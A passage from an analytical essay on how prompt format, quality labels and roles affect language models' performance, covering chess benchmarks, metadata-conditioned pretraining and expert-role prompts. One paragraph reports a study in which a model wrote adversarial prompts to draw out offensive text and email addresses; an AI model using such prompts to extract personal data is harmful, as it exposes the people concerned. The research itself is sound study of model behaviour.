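The filter also creates a problem for the sceptic's explanation. A model can infer that a player is weak only if it has learned what weak players do, and OpenAI had removed their games from the chess collection. If the weakest players GPT-4 had learned to imitate were rated 1800, it would play far better than a random program even when imitating them. Bad play after random moves would then look more like a response to unfamiliar input. The filter didn't cover other text, though, so GPT-4 probably read some beginners' games on forums. The paper describes the data for GPT-4 but not for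 the other models in the benchmark.

Even an unfiltered collection wouldn't rescue the explanation entirely, because nearly all beginners can beat a random program. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, an expanded version of the benchmark, estimated the random player's Elo rating at about −122. They give the average rating on the website Chess.com as 611. By the usual Elo formula, an average Chess.com player should score

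1 / (1 + 10^((−122 − 611)/400)) ≈ 98.5%

against the random player. The formula is unreliable across such a large gap, but the conclusion is safe. A model that imitated a poor human player would still win nearly all its games. To draw most of them, it would have to imitate someone who was hardly trying. (This isn't impossible. Carlini's joke opening led GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to play a move that a serious beginner would avoid.)

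### Models that never saw the random moves

A simpler problem with the objection is that neither version of the benchmark gave the models the opponent's earlier moves. Each turn was a new conversation, in which a model could get the current board but not the history of the game. Kolasani and colleagues left out the history partly because chess engines need only the position, and partly because in early trials it made some models worse at following instructions.

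So the models couldn't have inferred anything from a list of silly moves, but they could still have inferred something from the board. A random player soon produces strange positions, with its king wandering and its pieces left where the opponent can take them. One result suggests that these positions hardly affect play, at least by the strongest models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, on its low setting, had a rating of 758 based on games against a real chess engine. It scored 95% against the random player, with 27 wins and three draws, close to the 99% or so expected at that rating.

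Kolasani and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and OpenAI's o4-mini, both on low settings, with the full move history in the prompt. In the paper's sample list, White brings out the king on move three, moves a knight out and straight back, and later puts a bishop where Black can take it without losing anything in return. If seeing such moves lowers a model's estimate of how well it should play, its score should fall.

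The score counts a draw as half a win. When the history was added, Grok 3 Mini's score rose from 61.7% to 75.0% and o4-mini's from 73.3% to 76.7%. With only 30 games in each condition, chance could produce a difference of roughly 20 points, so these results don't show that the history helped, and they don't rule out modest harm. The blunder rate is more informative because every game contains many moves. With the history, o4-mini's blunder rate fell by 9.6 percentage points.

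In a second comparison, the prompt always included the board and the list of legal moves, so the model only had to choose one. Grok 3 Mini scored 71.7% without the history and 66.7% with it, and o4-mini scored 96.7% without it and 95.0% with it. These differences could also easily be due to chance. In *ChessArena*, withholding the history also made little difference, though the opponents weren't random.

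These results count against the sceptic's explanation for this benchmark, but they provide little evidence about base models, for which that explanation was always more plausible. Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini were trained extensively to solve problems correctly, which should make them less likely to match a bad opponent. They were also prompted for a good move, whereas a base model only continues a record. And the list used chess-engine notation, such as "e2e3", so it didn't look much like the PGN games people post online.

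The history also contained the model's own moves, which were mostly sensible, so even a model that estimated each player's skill from it would have had some evidence that Black was competent. A better test would give a base model the same position with two PGN histories, one in which only the opponent had played randomly and one in which both sides had. The closest test so far is Acher's experiment, in which GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct received all its opponent's random moves and still won nearly every game it completed.

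### How the models failed to win

The results for the 44 models that scored above zero show that most failures had little to do with the quality of the models' moves:

| How the games ended | 29 non-reasoning models | 15 reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Model broke the format or rules too often | 71.9% | 24.4% |
| Draw | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| Random player gave checkmate | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Model gave checkmate | 0.7% | 45.4% |

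Non-reasoning models usually lost because they didn't produce a valid command or a legal move within the allowed number of attempts. The random player checkmated these models in fewer than 3% of games. Over ten other models scored zero, often for the same reason. So the finding that most models can't reliably beat a random player is true of the whole task but a poor guide to how well they understand chess.

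GPT-4o, a non-reasoning chat model, never lost because of a formatting error, yet it drew 90% of its games and won only 3.3%. Its games averaged 195 moves out of a maximum of 200, so it mostly moved pieces around until it reached the limit. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max did much the same and won no games.

GPT-4.1-mini, another non-reasoning model, chose the best move, according to Stockfish, 4.1% of the time. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random choice would be the best one about 3% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its turns, where a blunder is a move that cuts the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The reasoning model o4-mini, on its medium setting, blundered on only 4.2% of its turns.

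GPT-4.1-mini was therefore playing barely better than its opponent, even though it couldn't see the opponent's moves. Saplin's own suspicion fits this better than quality inference does. A model given a list of legal moves and told to reply with one can complete the task without thinking about chess.

### How much the format changes the score

Kolasani and colleagues changed one part of the setup at a time for the two low-effort reasoning models:

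| Setup | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both always in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board drawn with letters | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Board in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board in FEN, no legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |

The standard setup drew the board with chess symbols. Switching to FEN, a standard one-line code for a chess position, raised o4-mini's score by nearly 22 points, and putting the board and legal moves directly in the prompt raised it by 23. Both gains are too large to be plausibly due to chance, even with 30 games. Against an opponent that moves at random, o4-mini lost about a quarter of the available points under the standard setup and almost none with either change.

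These changes made the task simpler or put the position in a form the model could read more easily. (FEN also includes castling rights, which the drawn board leaves out, but these rarely matter against a random player.) None of the changes made the prompt's author seem more skilled, so a higher score after rewriting a prompt does not by itself show that the old prompt implied a poor author.

The games in the last row used FEN as well as leaving out the list of legal moves, so o4-mini's 86.7% should be compared with its 95.0% with FEN and the list. Removing the list therefore lowered o4-mini's score by about 8 points, and it lowered Grok 3 Mini's by about 27. The main text of the paper instead compares o4-mini's 86.7% with 73.3%, its score without FEN, and describes the change as an increase. The list evidently helps some reasoning models, though its effect on models that answer immediately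 may differ.

The blogger Dynomight had met the same problem a year earlier, in November 2024, when testing a range of language models against a harder opponent, Stockfish on its lowest setting. Each model got the same query, which addressed it as a grandmaster. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), nearly all of them played badly, and only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was competitive.

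This surprised people who had assumed that any large base model could play decent chess. *Rauno's Shortform* discusses four explanations that Dynomight proposed. Training a model to follow instructions might destroy its chess ability, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct might have been trained on more chess games, its architecture might suit chess, or different kinds of training data might compete with one another. Rauno adds that better prompts might close part of the gap between OpenAI's models, because many of GPT-4's losses to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves.

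In Dynomight's second round of experiments, GPT-4o's chess recovered with three examples and repeated moves, which made the first explanation much less likely. Three examples can't teach a model chess, so GPT-4o's training as a chat assistant had hidden the ability without destroying it. The repeated moves probably helped because they put a normal game record right before the move it had to predict. A version of GPT-4o also drew 90% of its games with a random player in *LLM CHESS*, although it may have been a different one.

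Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training on examples of the task. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, found the results from prompts more convincing. One good reason to agree is that fine-tuning can also teach a model new chess. Willison also noted that only OpenAI had so far produced a model with any talent for chess, and attributed this to its collection of games by players rated 1800 or higher. That would support Dynomight's second explanation.

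Small changes in format sometimes had large effects. Dynomight found that open models played "much, much worse" if the prompt ended with a space after the move number. Models usually receive a space and the word after it as a single token, so a prompt that ends in a space breaks the text where training data rarely does. This is a very clear case of unfamiliar input hurting play, because a stray space is no evidence that a chess player is weak.

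When an OpenAI model failed to produce a legal move in ten attempts, Dynomight chose one at random. This added some noise, because a model that struggled with the format could end up playing partly random chess, and its record would not distinguish the random moves from its own.

An earlier result required no training or worked examples. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a "magic prompt", in which the user sends the full record of the game at every turn instead of just the latest move. With this prompt, ChatGPT-3.5 played legally and passably well for about 30 moves, though it could hardly play a legal game otherwise. In the sample record, the user, playing White, opens with odd moves and leaves a knight under attack, while Black's replies are reasonable. This is only one opening, but the user's bad moves didn't immediately make ChatGPT-3.5 play badly too.

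In experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, the better format kept its advantage even after fine-tuning, although the model could have got used to either format. Testers who rely on a little training to reveal what a model can do may therefore still underestimate it if they choose a poor format. Chess has a good, long-established format in PGN, but for many other tasks nobody knows what the equivalent would be.

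### Reliability as a separate question

There is a reasonable case for taking the low scores at face value. Someone who can play chess can play it on a wooden board, on a screen or by post. If a model loses that ability when the board is drawn differently, the ability is limited, and users who don't know the right format can't benefit from it. Marcus and Davis made a similar objection to better prompts for GPT-3.

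Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, turned this view into a benchmark. They argue that most tests measure what a model can do at its best (its ceiling) and hide what it does every time (its floor). Their 544 questions are easy for people. One is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model has to answer consistently across variants and repeated attempts.

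The difference between a ceiling and a floor can be very large. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then its chances over four attempts are

at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)⁴

four successes: p⁴

In four attempts, a model that is right 80% of the time will succeed at least once in 99.8% of cases, but it will succeed all four times in only 41%. Gwern's maxim about sampling and knowledge concerns the first number, but the second is the one that matters to someone who wants to leave a model to work alone.

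The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They succeeded at least once in four attempts for every family, but the average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success. The gap between these two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models, so a weaker model can look nearly perfect when one success is enough but poor when it must succeed consistently.

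These figures probably overstate how often models fail at everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, and they favoured failures that people would find shocking. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results measure how well models read pictures more than how well they read text. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that models made significant progress on the questions over the previous six months.

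The exam's variants are all clearly written, so it doesn't test the effect of a careless or strange prompt. But it supports the general point that succeeding once is different from succeeding consistently. Consistency is unusually important in chess, because a single illegal move or a lost queen can undo thirty good moves.

The low scores are misleading only when someone uses them to support a claim about ability. A company that planned to run o4-mini through the standard *LLM CHESS* commands should expect 73.3%. But o4-mini can reliably beat a random player, as it did when the prompt included the board and the legal moves and its score rose to 96.7%. Kolasani and colleagues changed the format for only two reasoning models, so it is unknown how many other models, including the non-reasoning ones, would also improve.

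### How well language models play now

General-purpose language models are still far weaker at chess than at mathematics or programming. In August 2025, eight of them competed in a tournament on Kaggle, Google's platform for AI competitions. OpenAI's o3 won without losing a game, beating xAI's Grok 4 in a final where Grok repeatedly lost its queen. According to The Federal's *OpenAI vs Grok vs Gemini in world's first AI chess tournament*, Magnus Carlsen estimated Grok's strength at about 800 Elo and o3's at about 1200.

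Carlsen's figure for o3 is more than 400 points above the 758 in *LLM CHESS*. He was judging by eye, and the benchmark used o3's low setting and a different format, so each figure could be fair for the games it was based on. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had taken the top places in Kaggle's chess rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Such rankings compare the models only with each other.

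In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, the blogger jonathan (July 2026) judged language models "barely at the novice level". The post draws on ChessBench, a benchmark run by the machine learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield, in which even the best model forfeited up to 8.5% of its games through illegal moves, and weaker ones up to about a third.

These forfeits are good evidence that the models still lose track of the board. The post's stronger conclusion, that they lack an adequate internal model of it, comes from a summary by Claude Sonnet 5, which had at first resisted the blogger's view, so it adds little to the figures. An illegal move shows that something went wrong on that turn, but not whether the same model would have kept track with a different notation or with the position in the prompt. The July figures don't cover models released since then.

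A language model can play chess at grandmaster strength with help from a chess engine. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model with 4 billion parameters and a rating of 2697. Queen contains a network from the chess engine Leela that processes the board position, and the language model turns the network's output into a move and an explanation. The network alone has a rating of 2987. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the language model without the network has a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

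The 514 rating is a harsh measure of what a language model knows about chess, because Queen had learned to rely on the part the researchers removed. A run of 32 losses also gives only an upper limit on a player's rating. Still, we can learn almost nothing from the 2697 rating about how well an ordinary language model would play, since most of the chess skill came from the engine.

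## Training models with explicit labels for quality or skill

Karvonen's chess models had to infer the players' skill from the moves. Developers can instead label each training text with its quality, then ask for high quality when they use the model. In the mixture formula, the label replaces the model's estimate of the author, p(q | context), with a stated value. In the invented chess example, a perfectly reliable "strong player" label would keep the predicted chance of a good move at 90% after two blunders, instead of about 40%.

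*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes an early model of this kind, trained at Salesforce. Each stretch of training text started with a control code, such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews". Given "Reviews" and "Rating: 5.0", the model wrote a positive review of a hair product, and with "Rating: 1.0" instead, it wrote a complaint about a flimsy case. Web addresses, even made-up ones, also worked as codes. Given an address for a CNN story about a US president meeting the British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush, Obama or Trump, depending on the year in the address.

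Keskar and colleagues also used Bayes' rule, as in the mixture formula, to find the most likely code for a given text. The results were sensitive to small changes in the text. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the most likely source from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations.

### Marking sentences as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used conditional training, a method that labels training data to stop models from imitating the worst of it. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, each to avoid either offensive text, personal information such as email addresses, or Python code that breaks the PEP8 style guide.

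A program first scored every sentence or line of code. For offensive text, the program was a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. For personal information and code style, it counted violations per character. The researchers then put a "good" marker before each segment that met a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The threshold for personal information and code style was zero, so a segment with a single violation got a "bad" marker. The researchers left 1% of segments unmarked so that the models would also be trained on ordinary text. Marking each segment separately worked much better than marking whole documents.

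The models learned to predict both the text and the markers. To generate text, the researchers started with a "good" marker and set the probability of a "bad" one to zero. When writing code, a model could add a new "good" marker before each line, and the researchers removed these markers afterwards.

Conditional training, which lets a model learn from bad text without imitating it, cut the average toxicity score of the generated text by 92%, from 0.0141 with standard training to 0.0011. Filtering, which removes the worst documents before training, also prevented a lot of undesirable output. But for personal information and code, it moved the models' predictions further from those of larger OpenAI models, a distance the researchers used as a rough measure of lost ability.

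Labels worked better the earlier they were introduced in training. The score for personal information was 0.0013 when labels were present throughout, 0.0018 when they appeared only in the second half, and 0.0023 when they appeared only in the last tenth.

The method did little harm to the models' language ability, and they were slightly better than standard models at predicting the last word of a passage. But the model trained with style markers solved fewer HumanEval problems than the standard one, even when the researchers asked it for "good" code. The markers rated only the style of each line, so asking for "good" code wasn't asking for correct code. The request might still have helped if tidy lines were a strong sign of a skilled programmer, but a model this small may not have had much skill to bring out.

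Over ten rounds, Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts designed to draw out bad text. On average, conditional training held up much better than standard training against prompts for offensive text and personal information, though the scores kept rising with each round. The most effective prompt for personal information was a list of five email addresses. It gave the conditionally trained model a score of 0.058, worse than the 0.036 from the best prompt against the standard model. The list followed a "good" marker, which should never have come before an email address in training. So a label is only one piece of evidence, and the text after it can outweigh it. Copying would also explain this result, since the model could have continued the list by adding another address.

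*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a variant that scatters a warning marker through unsafe training text and adds no label to safe text. During generation, the program steers away from continuations after which the model is likely to predict the marker. This works only if the model can infer from the text whether the marker applies.

### Labels for sources and for quality

Website names are easy labels to collect because most training text comes with one. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the site before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests with no label in the prompt. A standard model scored 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach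 56.7%. The researchers trained each model only once, so a one-point gain isn't strong evidence by itself, but they found similar gains with other model sizes and collections of text.

Replacing each site's name with a random string worked equally well, so the labels only had to show which documents came from the same site, not which sites were reputable.

Labels in the prompt also affected the model's answers. On a test of everyday knowledge, with no worked examples, the model scored 54.7% without a label. It scored 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the name of the trivia site Fact Monster. The questions were the same, so the score without a label understated what the model could do. The Fact Monster gain may not be due to quality alone, because a trivia site's name also signals that factual questions and answers will follow.

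Labels that rate quality directly have had mixed results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on web pages labelled from 0 to 5 for educational value. These labels didn't speed up learning. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model averaged 46.6% on nine tests, against 46.7% for a standard model. Asking for a quality score of 5 raised its average only to 47.0%. Full web addresses raised the average to 47.8%. The researchers could not reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' training schedule.

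Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, found a much larger effect. At NVIDIA, they had a language model rate documents on qualities such as expertise, accuracy and writing style, and combined the ratings into a label from "low" to "high". They then trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch with these labels. Its average score was 48.7%, compared with 43.1% for standard training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 35.8% to 50.2%.

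When Cui and colleagues continued training an existing model on labelled mathematics or code, the benefit almost disappeared if the prompt contained no label. The labels therefore let users request better work, but didn't make the model better in general. The researchers also gave the standard model a choice of the same labels in its prompts, so the wording of the prompt can't explain the gain.

In the run from scratch, only certain mathematics and code documents had labels, so prompting with "high" indicated mathematics or code as well as high quality. Comparing scores under "high" and "low" labels would help separate these two effects.

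The difference between the two studies may come from their data. Fan and colleagues used data that was already high quality, which left less for a quality label to distinguish. Cui and colleagues likewise found gains of only 0.8 to 1.7 points when they added labels to carefully chosen examples late in training.

### What a labelled model may fail to learn

If a label always states the quality or source of a text, a model gets little practice at inferring either from the text itself. When Gao and colleagues kept the site names until the end of training, the model's average score without a label fell to 50.3%, more than five points below the standard model's.

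Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this problem with an artificial language. Its grammar had five levels, with two possible sets of rules at each, which made 32 combinations. In training, half of the sentences came with labels that stated the rules for one, three or all five levels. Other models had no labels at all. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it completed the sentence grammatically:

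| Levels labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given only five tokens, models trained with three or five labels nearly always failed. With longer prompts, models trained with one or three labels usually did slightly better than models trained without labels. Linear probes showed a similar pattern. After five tokens, a probe could identify the grammar from the activations of models trained without labels, but did no better than chance on models trained with three or five labels. At 50 to 100 tokens, the difference had mostly disappeared.

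Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a version of the mixture formula in which the hidden variable is the label. Labelled sentences give the model practice at the first factor, continuing a sentence whose grammar is known, but not at the second, inferring the grammar from the text, because the label provides it. A long prompt contains enough evidence for even a model with little practice to infer the grammar, and the model then benefits from having learned the first factor well.

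The drop from 81% to zero probably exaggerates the problem. Without labels in the prompt, all the models predicted the next token almost equally well, even near the start of a sentence. With one-token prompts, the models seem to have got either every sentence right or every sentence wrong, which suggests that they always wrote their most probable token. If so, a short prompt leads to only a few different sentences, and a slight change in the probabilities could make them all wrong. The probe results are better evidence that the labelled models had trouble inferring the grammar.

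Results from real text support a milder version of the claim. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, training with web addresses raised the average score by 1.1 points when the prompt contained five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when it contained none. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that probes predicted a document's topic more accurately from models trained with detailed labels than from those trained with coarse ones, so more detailed labels don't always weaken inference.

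Conditional training may avoid some of the problem, because a model that has to predict the next "good" or "bad" marker from the preceding sentences gets practice at inferring quality.

A model that is bad at judging quality from a short text should be less affected by a few mistakes in it, so weaker inference could be useful when prompts are careless. Putting buggy examples before a new problem, as OpenAI did with Codex, would be a good way to test whether such a model is less affected.

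### What a low rating changes in Maia-2

Maia-2 is a chess model that predicts human moves from the current position and both players' ratings, which are grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 or more. It doesn't receive the earlier moves, so it relies on the ratings instead of inferring skill from past play. The same network handles every rating, so researchers can check whether a low rating removes knowledge or only changes how the model uses it.

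Jiao and colleagues at the University of Toronto collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating and found the best move at the highest. They trained linear probes to detect 172 facts about each position, such as whether a knight was attacking two more valuable pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate, and this hardly varied with the rating. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. So the rating changed the network's activations, but it had only a small effect on how they encoded these facts.

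This shows that Maia-2 still represents threats when it's set to play weakly, but not that it represents the strong move. All 172 facts can be worked out from the current board without looking ahead, and 128 of them state whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Maia-2 processes the board before the rating has any effect, so it could easily still represent such facts at a low rating. In *Maia-2* (2024), which introduced the model, probes became more accurate at higher ratings for some concepts, but their accuracy barely changed for concepts close to the basic rules. The facts in the newer study are mostly close to the basic rules too, so the two results may not conflict.

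To look for the strong moves themselves, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final activations into a move. They trained a separate layer for each of 71 facts, using positions where the best move dealt with that fact, such as by capturing a poorly defended piece. They also tried amplifying internal features associated with each fact, and amplifying randomly chosen features as a control:

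| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

With an output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating, Maia-2 still chose the best move in 80.0% of new positions when the rating was below 1200. This suggests that the low-rating activations contain most of what is needed to find the best move.

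But the researchers kept only positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. The 14.4% therefore doesn't describe Maia-2's normal play at low ratings.

The choice of positions also revealed part of the answer. For example, if an output layer handles positions in which the opponent's piece on e4 has too few defenders and the best move captures it, the layer can learn to capture on e4 every time. It then only has to choose which piece to use, not work out which square matters. On positions chosen for other facts, these layers did worse on average than the original layer at all but the lowest ratings. A useful comparison would be a simple rule that always captures on the given square with the least valuable piece. If the rule scored nearly 80%, the retrained layers' results would be weak evidence of what Maia-2 represents.

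Amplifying the relevant features gives the model a similar hint, since the researchers had to choose which fact mattered in each position. Amplifying random features barely helped, so disturbing the network wasn't enough to produce the gain. Karvonen's skill vector wasn't tested against a random control like this, but it gave the model no such hint, so his result is better evidence that a model can play weakly while still being able to find strong moves.

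### Asking for more than the training data contains

A "high" label is a request for text like the best in the training data. It's less clear what a model should do with a label higher than any in the data, such as a rating of 3000 when no player in the data is above 2000. But a model can sometimes outperform everyone it learned from without being given such a label.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models of 50 million parameters on Lichess games by players rated only up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw the moves and results but no ratings, so a prompt could not specify a strong player. The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours the most probable moves. At a temperature of 1, the model draws moves in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one.

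If each player in the training data is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a model that imitates the data perfectly at a temperature of 1 plays an even mixture of the players' moves. Its results are the average of theirs, so it can't outperform the best player.

A low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose there are five players and five kinds of position, and each player blunders in a different kind, so each is right 80% of the time. In every kind of position, four of the five play the right move, so a program that always picks the most probable move is right 100% of the time. If all five made the same blunder in the same kind of position, the program would make it too and be right only 80% of the time.

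The experiments partly matched this theory. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. In the first model's games, the low temperature raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, as expected if the vote mainly removed occasional blunders.

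The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed its data. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied, so their mistakes cancel out less. They did find less variety in those players' games, but could measure it only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames. A simpler explanation is that a network of this size, trained this way, can't play much better than 1500, which is about where all three models ended up. Karvonen's larger model had the same number of parameters and also played below the average player in its training data. Training a larger network on the same games would help decide between these explanations.

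The same researchers found that low temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. They stress that removing errors in this way does not show that a model can find solutions that human experts could not. This limit applies to learning by imitation, and training that rewards good results can take a model further.

Labels and voting can be combined, with a label selecting the strongest group and a low temperature removing its members' individual mistakes. Jiao and colleagues did much the same with Maia-2, taking its most probable move for a given rating. But in their chess positions, voting failed at the lowest rating, where the most probable move was itself a blunder.

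## Expert roles, user background and careless writing in chat models

Control codes and skill ratings work because developers put them in the training data. People try something similar with ordinary chat models when they begin a prompt with "You are an expert mathematician". A prompt may also reveal the user's background, and its spelling and style suggest how careful the user is. If training as an assistant made a model always answer as the same competent author, none of these cues would affect its accuracy.

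A role describes the author of the answer, so it directly affects p(q | context) in the mixture formula. A description of the user is only indirect evidence about q, because an assistant doesn't have to be as ignorant as the person it is helping. Careless writing is also indirect evidence, and it can make the question harder to understand.

### Roles assigned to the model

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, prompted early chat models with the words "If you were a" followed by a role. They ran all three tests on Vicuna-13B, an open model, and one of them also on ChatGPT.

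In the first test, Vicuna chose between two gambles with different average payouts in each of ten rounds, and could see what its earlier choices had earned. The researchers ran 2,000 of these games for each character age and each of six prompt wordings. Vicuna earned more when it played older characters, up to the age of 20. Ages from 20 to 60 made no significant difference.

In the second test, Vicuna answered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It did best when it played an expert in the question's subject, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worst as an expert in an unrelated one. In the third, the models described types of bird and car in 45 words, and an image classifier matched photographs to the descriptions. With ChatGPT's car descriptions, the classifier was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT played a two-year-old and 54.9% when it played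 a 20-year-old.

Poor answers were often the correct response to these prompts. A two-year-old can't describe 196 cars well enough to tell them apart, so a model playing that role accurately would give vague descriptions. The MMLU prompt asked which answer the model would choose if it were, say, a law expert, and a law expert might well get a physics question wrong. These results show that chat models can follow an instruction to be less competent, but not that they infer incompetence from evidence.

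Some of the roles were unrelated to skill. ChatGPT described both birds and cars better when playing a white person than when playing a black person, while Vicuna described cars better when playing a black person. These differences are more likely to come from stereotypes in the training text than from any estimate of the author's competence.

Salewski and colleagues compared expert roles with neutral roles such as "average student", but not with a prompt with no role. *Playing Pretend*, a December 2025 report from researchers at the Wharton School, included that control. It tested six models on difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Calling the model an expert in the subject made no significant difference to accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Low-knowledge roles, such as a layperson, a young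 child or a toddler, often lowered accuracy.

Others have found the same lack of benefit from expert roles. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 750 reasoning questions they had checked by hand. An expert role raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point on average, which wasn't statistically significant. This result is consistent with a gain of two or three points, but not with a large one.

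A small experiment with a single puzzle in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) shows that a role can fail to bring out an ability the model has. The model had to realise that someone going to a car wash should drive there. It failed all 20 times without a role and all 20 times as an expert adviser. When the prompt also included a template for reasoning through the situation, it succeeded 17 times out of 20.

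### Whether roles do more harm than good

The Wharton results suggest that roles lower performance more easily than they raise it. Figures in *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) allow a closer check. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B under 16 roles, including experts, levels of education, jobs and character traits. They then trained the model further, rewarding correct answers to school mathematics problems, and tested it again.

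| Test | Training | Worst role | Average | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Original | 81.1% | 83.5% | 84.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Rewarded for correct answers | 84.0% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | Original | 28.6% | 42.5% | 46.0% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | Rewarded for correct answers | 34.0% | 46.8% | 49.6% |
| Easy programming (LiveCodeBench) | Original | 22.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
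| Easy programming (LiveCodeBench) | Rewarded for correct answers | 21.8% | 26.4% | 30.3% |

On the harder mathematics problems, the original model's worst role was 13.9 points below the average and its best role only 3.5 points above. But the standard deviation was just 3.8 points. By a rough calculation, the worst role alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the variance, so one role did great harm and most of the others made little difference. On easy programming problems, the asymmetry ran the other way, with the best role 5 points above the average and the worst 2.9 below. The asymmetry is therefore real in some tests but isn't a general rule. (The average here is over all the roles, so it isn't quite the score with no role.)

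The mixture formula gives a reason to expect the asymmetry. In the invented chess example, the strong player finds good moves 90% of the time and the weak player 40%. If training as an assistant has made the model assign a 95% probability to its author being the strong player, it will find good moves 87.5% of the time. Calling it an expert can raise that rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, while a prompt that implies it is weak can lower it by up to 47.5. Karvonen's chess model showed the same pattern after a normal start, when adding the skill vector helped a little and subtracting it made its play much worse.

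The prediction is the same if the model is just following instructions, though. A model that already answers as well as it can won't improve much when told to be an expert, but it can easily act like a small child when told to. Oh and colleagues had another model judge which of two models sounded more like a kindergartener when given that role. The judge preferred Llama 3.1 8B in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen3-32B, which had been rewarded for correct answers, in 33.0%. The accuracy of Qwen models also varied less from role to role, perhaps partly because they played the roles less fully.

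Oh and colleagues explain the effect of such training with a version of the mixture formula in which the hidden variable is the style of the answer. A role makes some styles more likely, and some styles lead to correct answers more often than others. Suppose that under a given role the model is right with probability μ. In their idealised account, if training includes a variety of roles, it raises this probability to

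kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ)

where k measures how strongly the training favours correct answers. With k = 10, a role under which the model was right 30% of the time rises to 81%, and one at 60% rises to 94%. The gap between the roles shrinks from 30 points to 13. The experiment agreed with this in mathematics. When Oh and colleagues included a variety of roles in the training, the worst score on the harder problems rose from 34.0% to 41.0%, while the average rose only from 46.8% to 47.1%.

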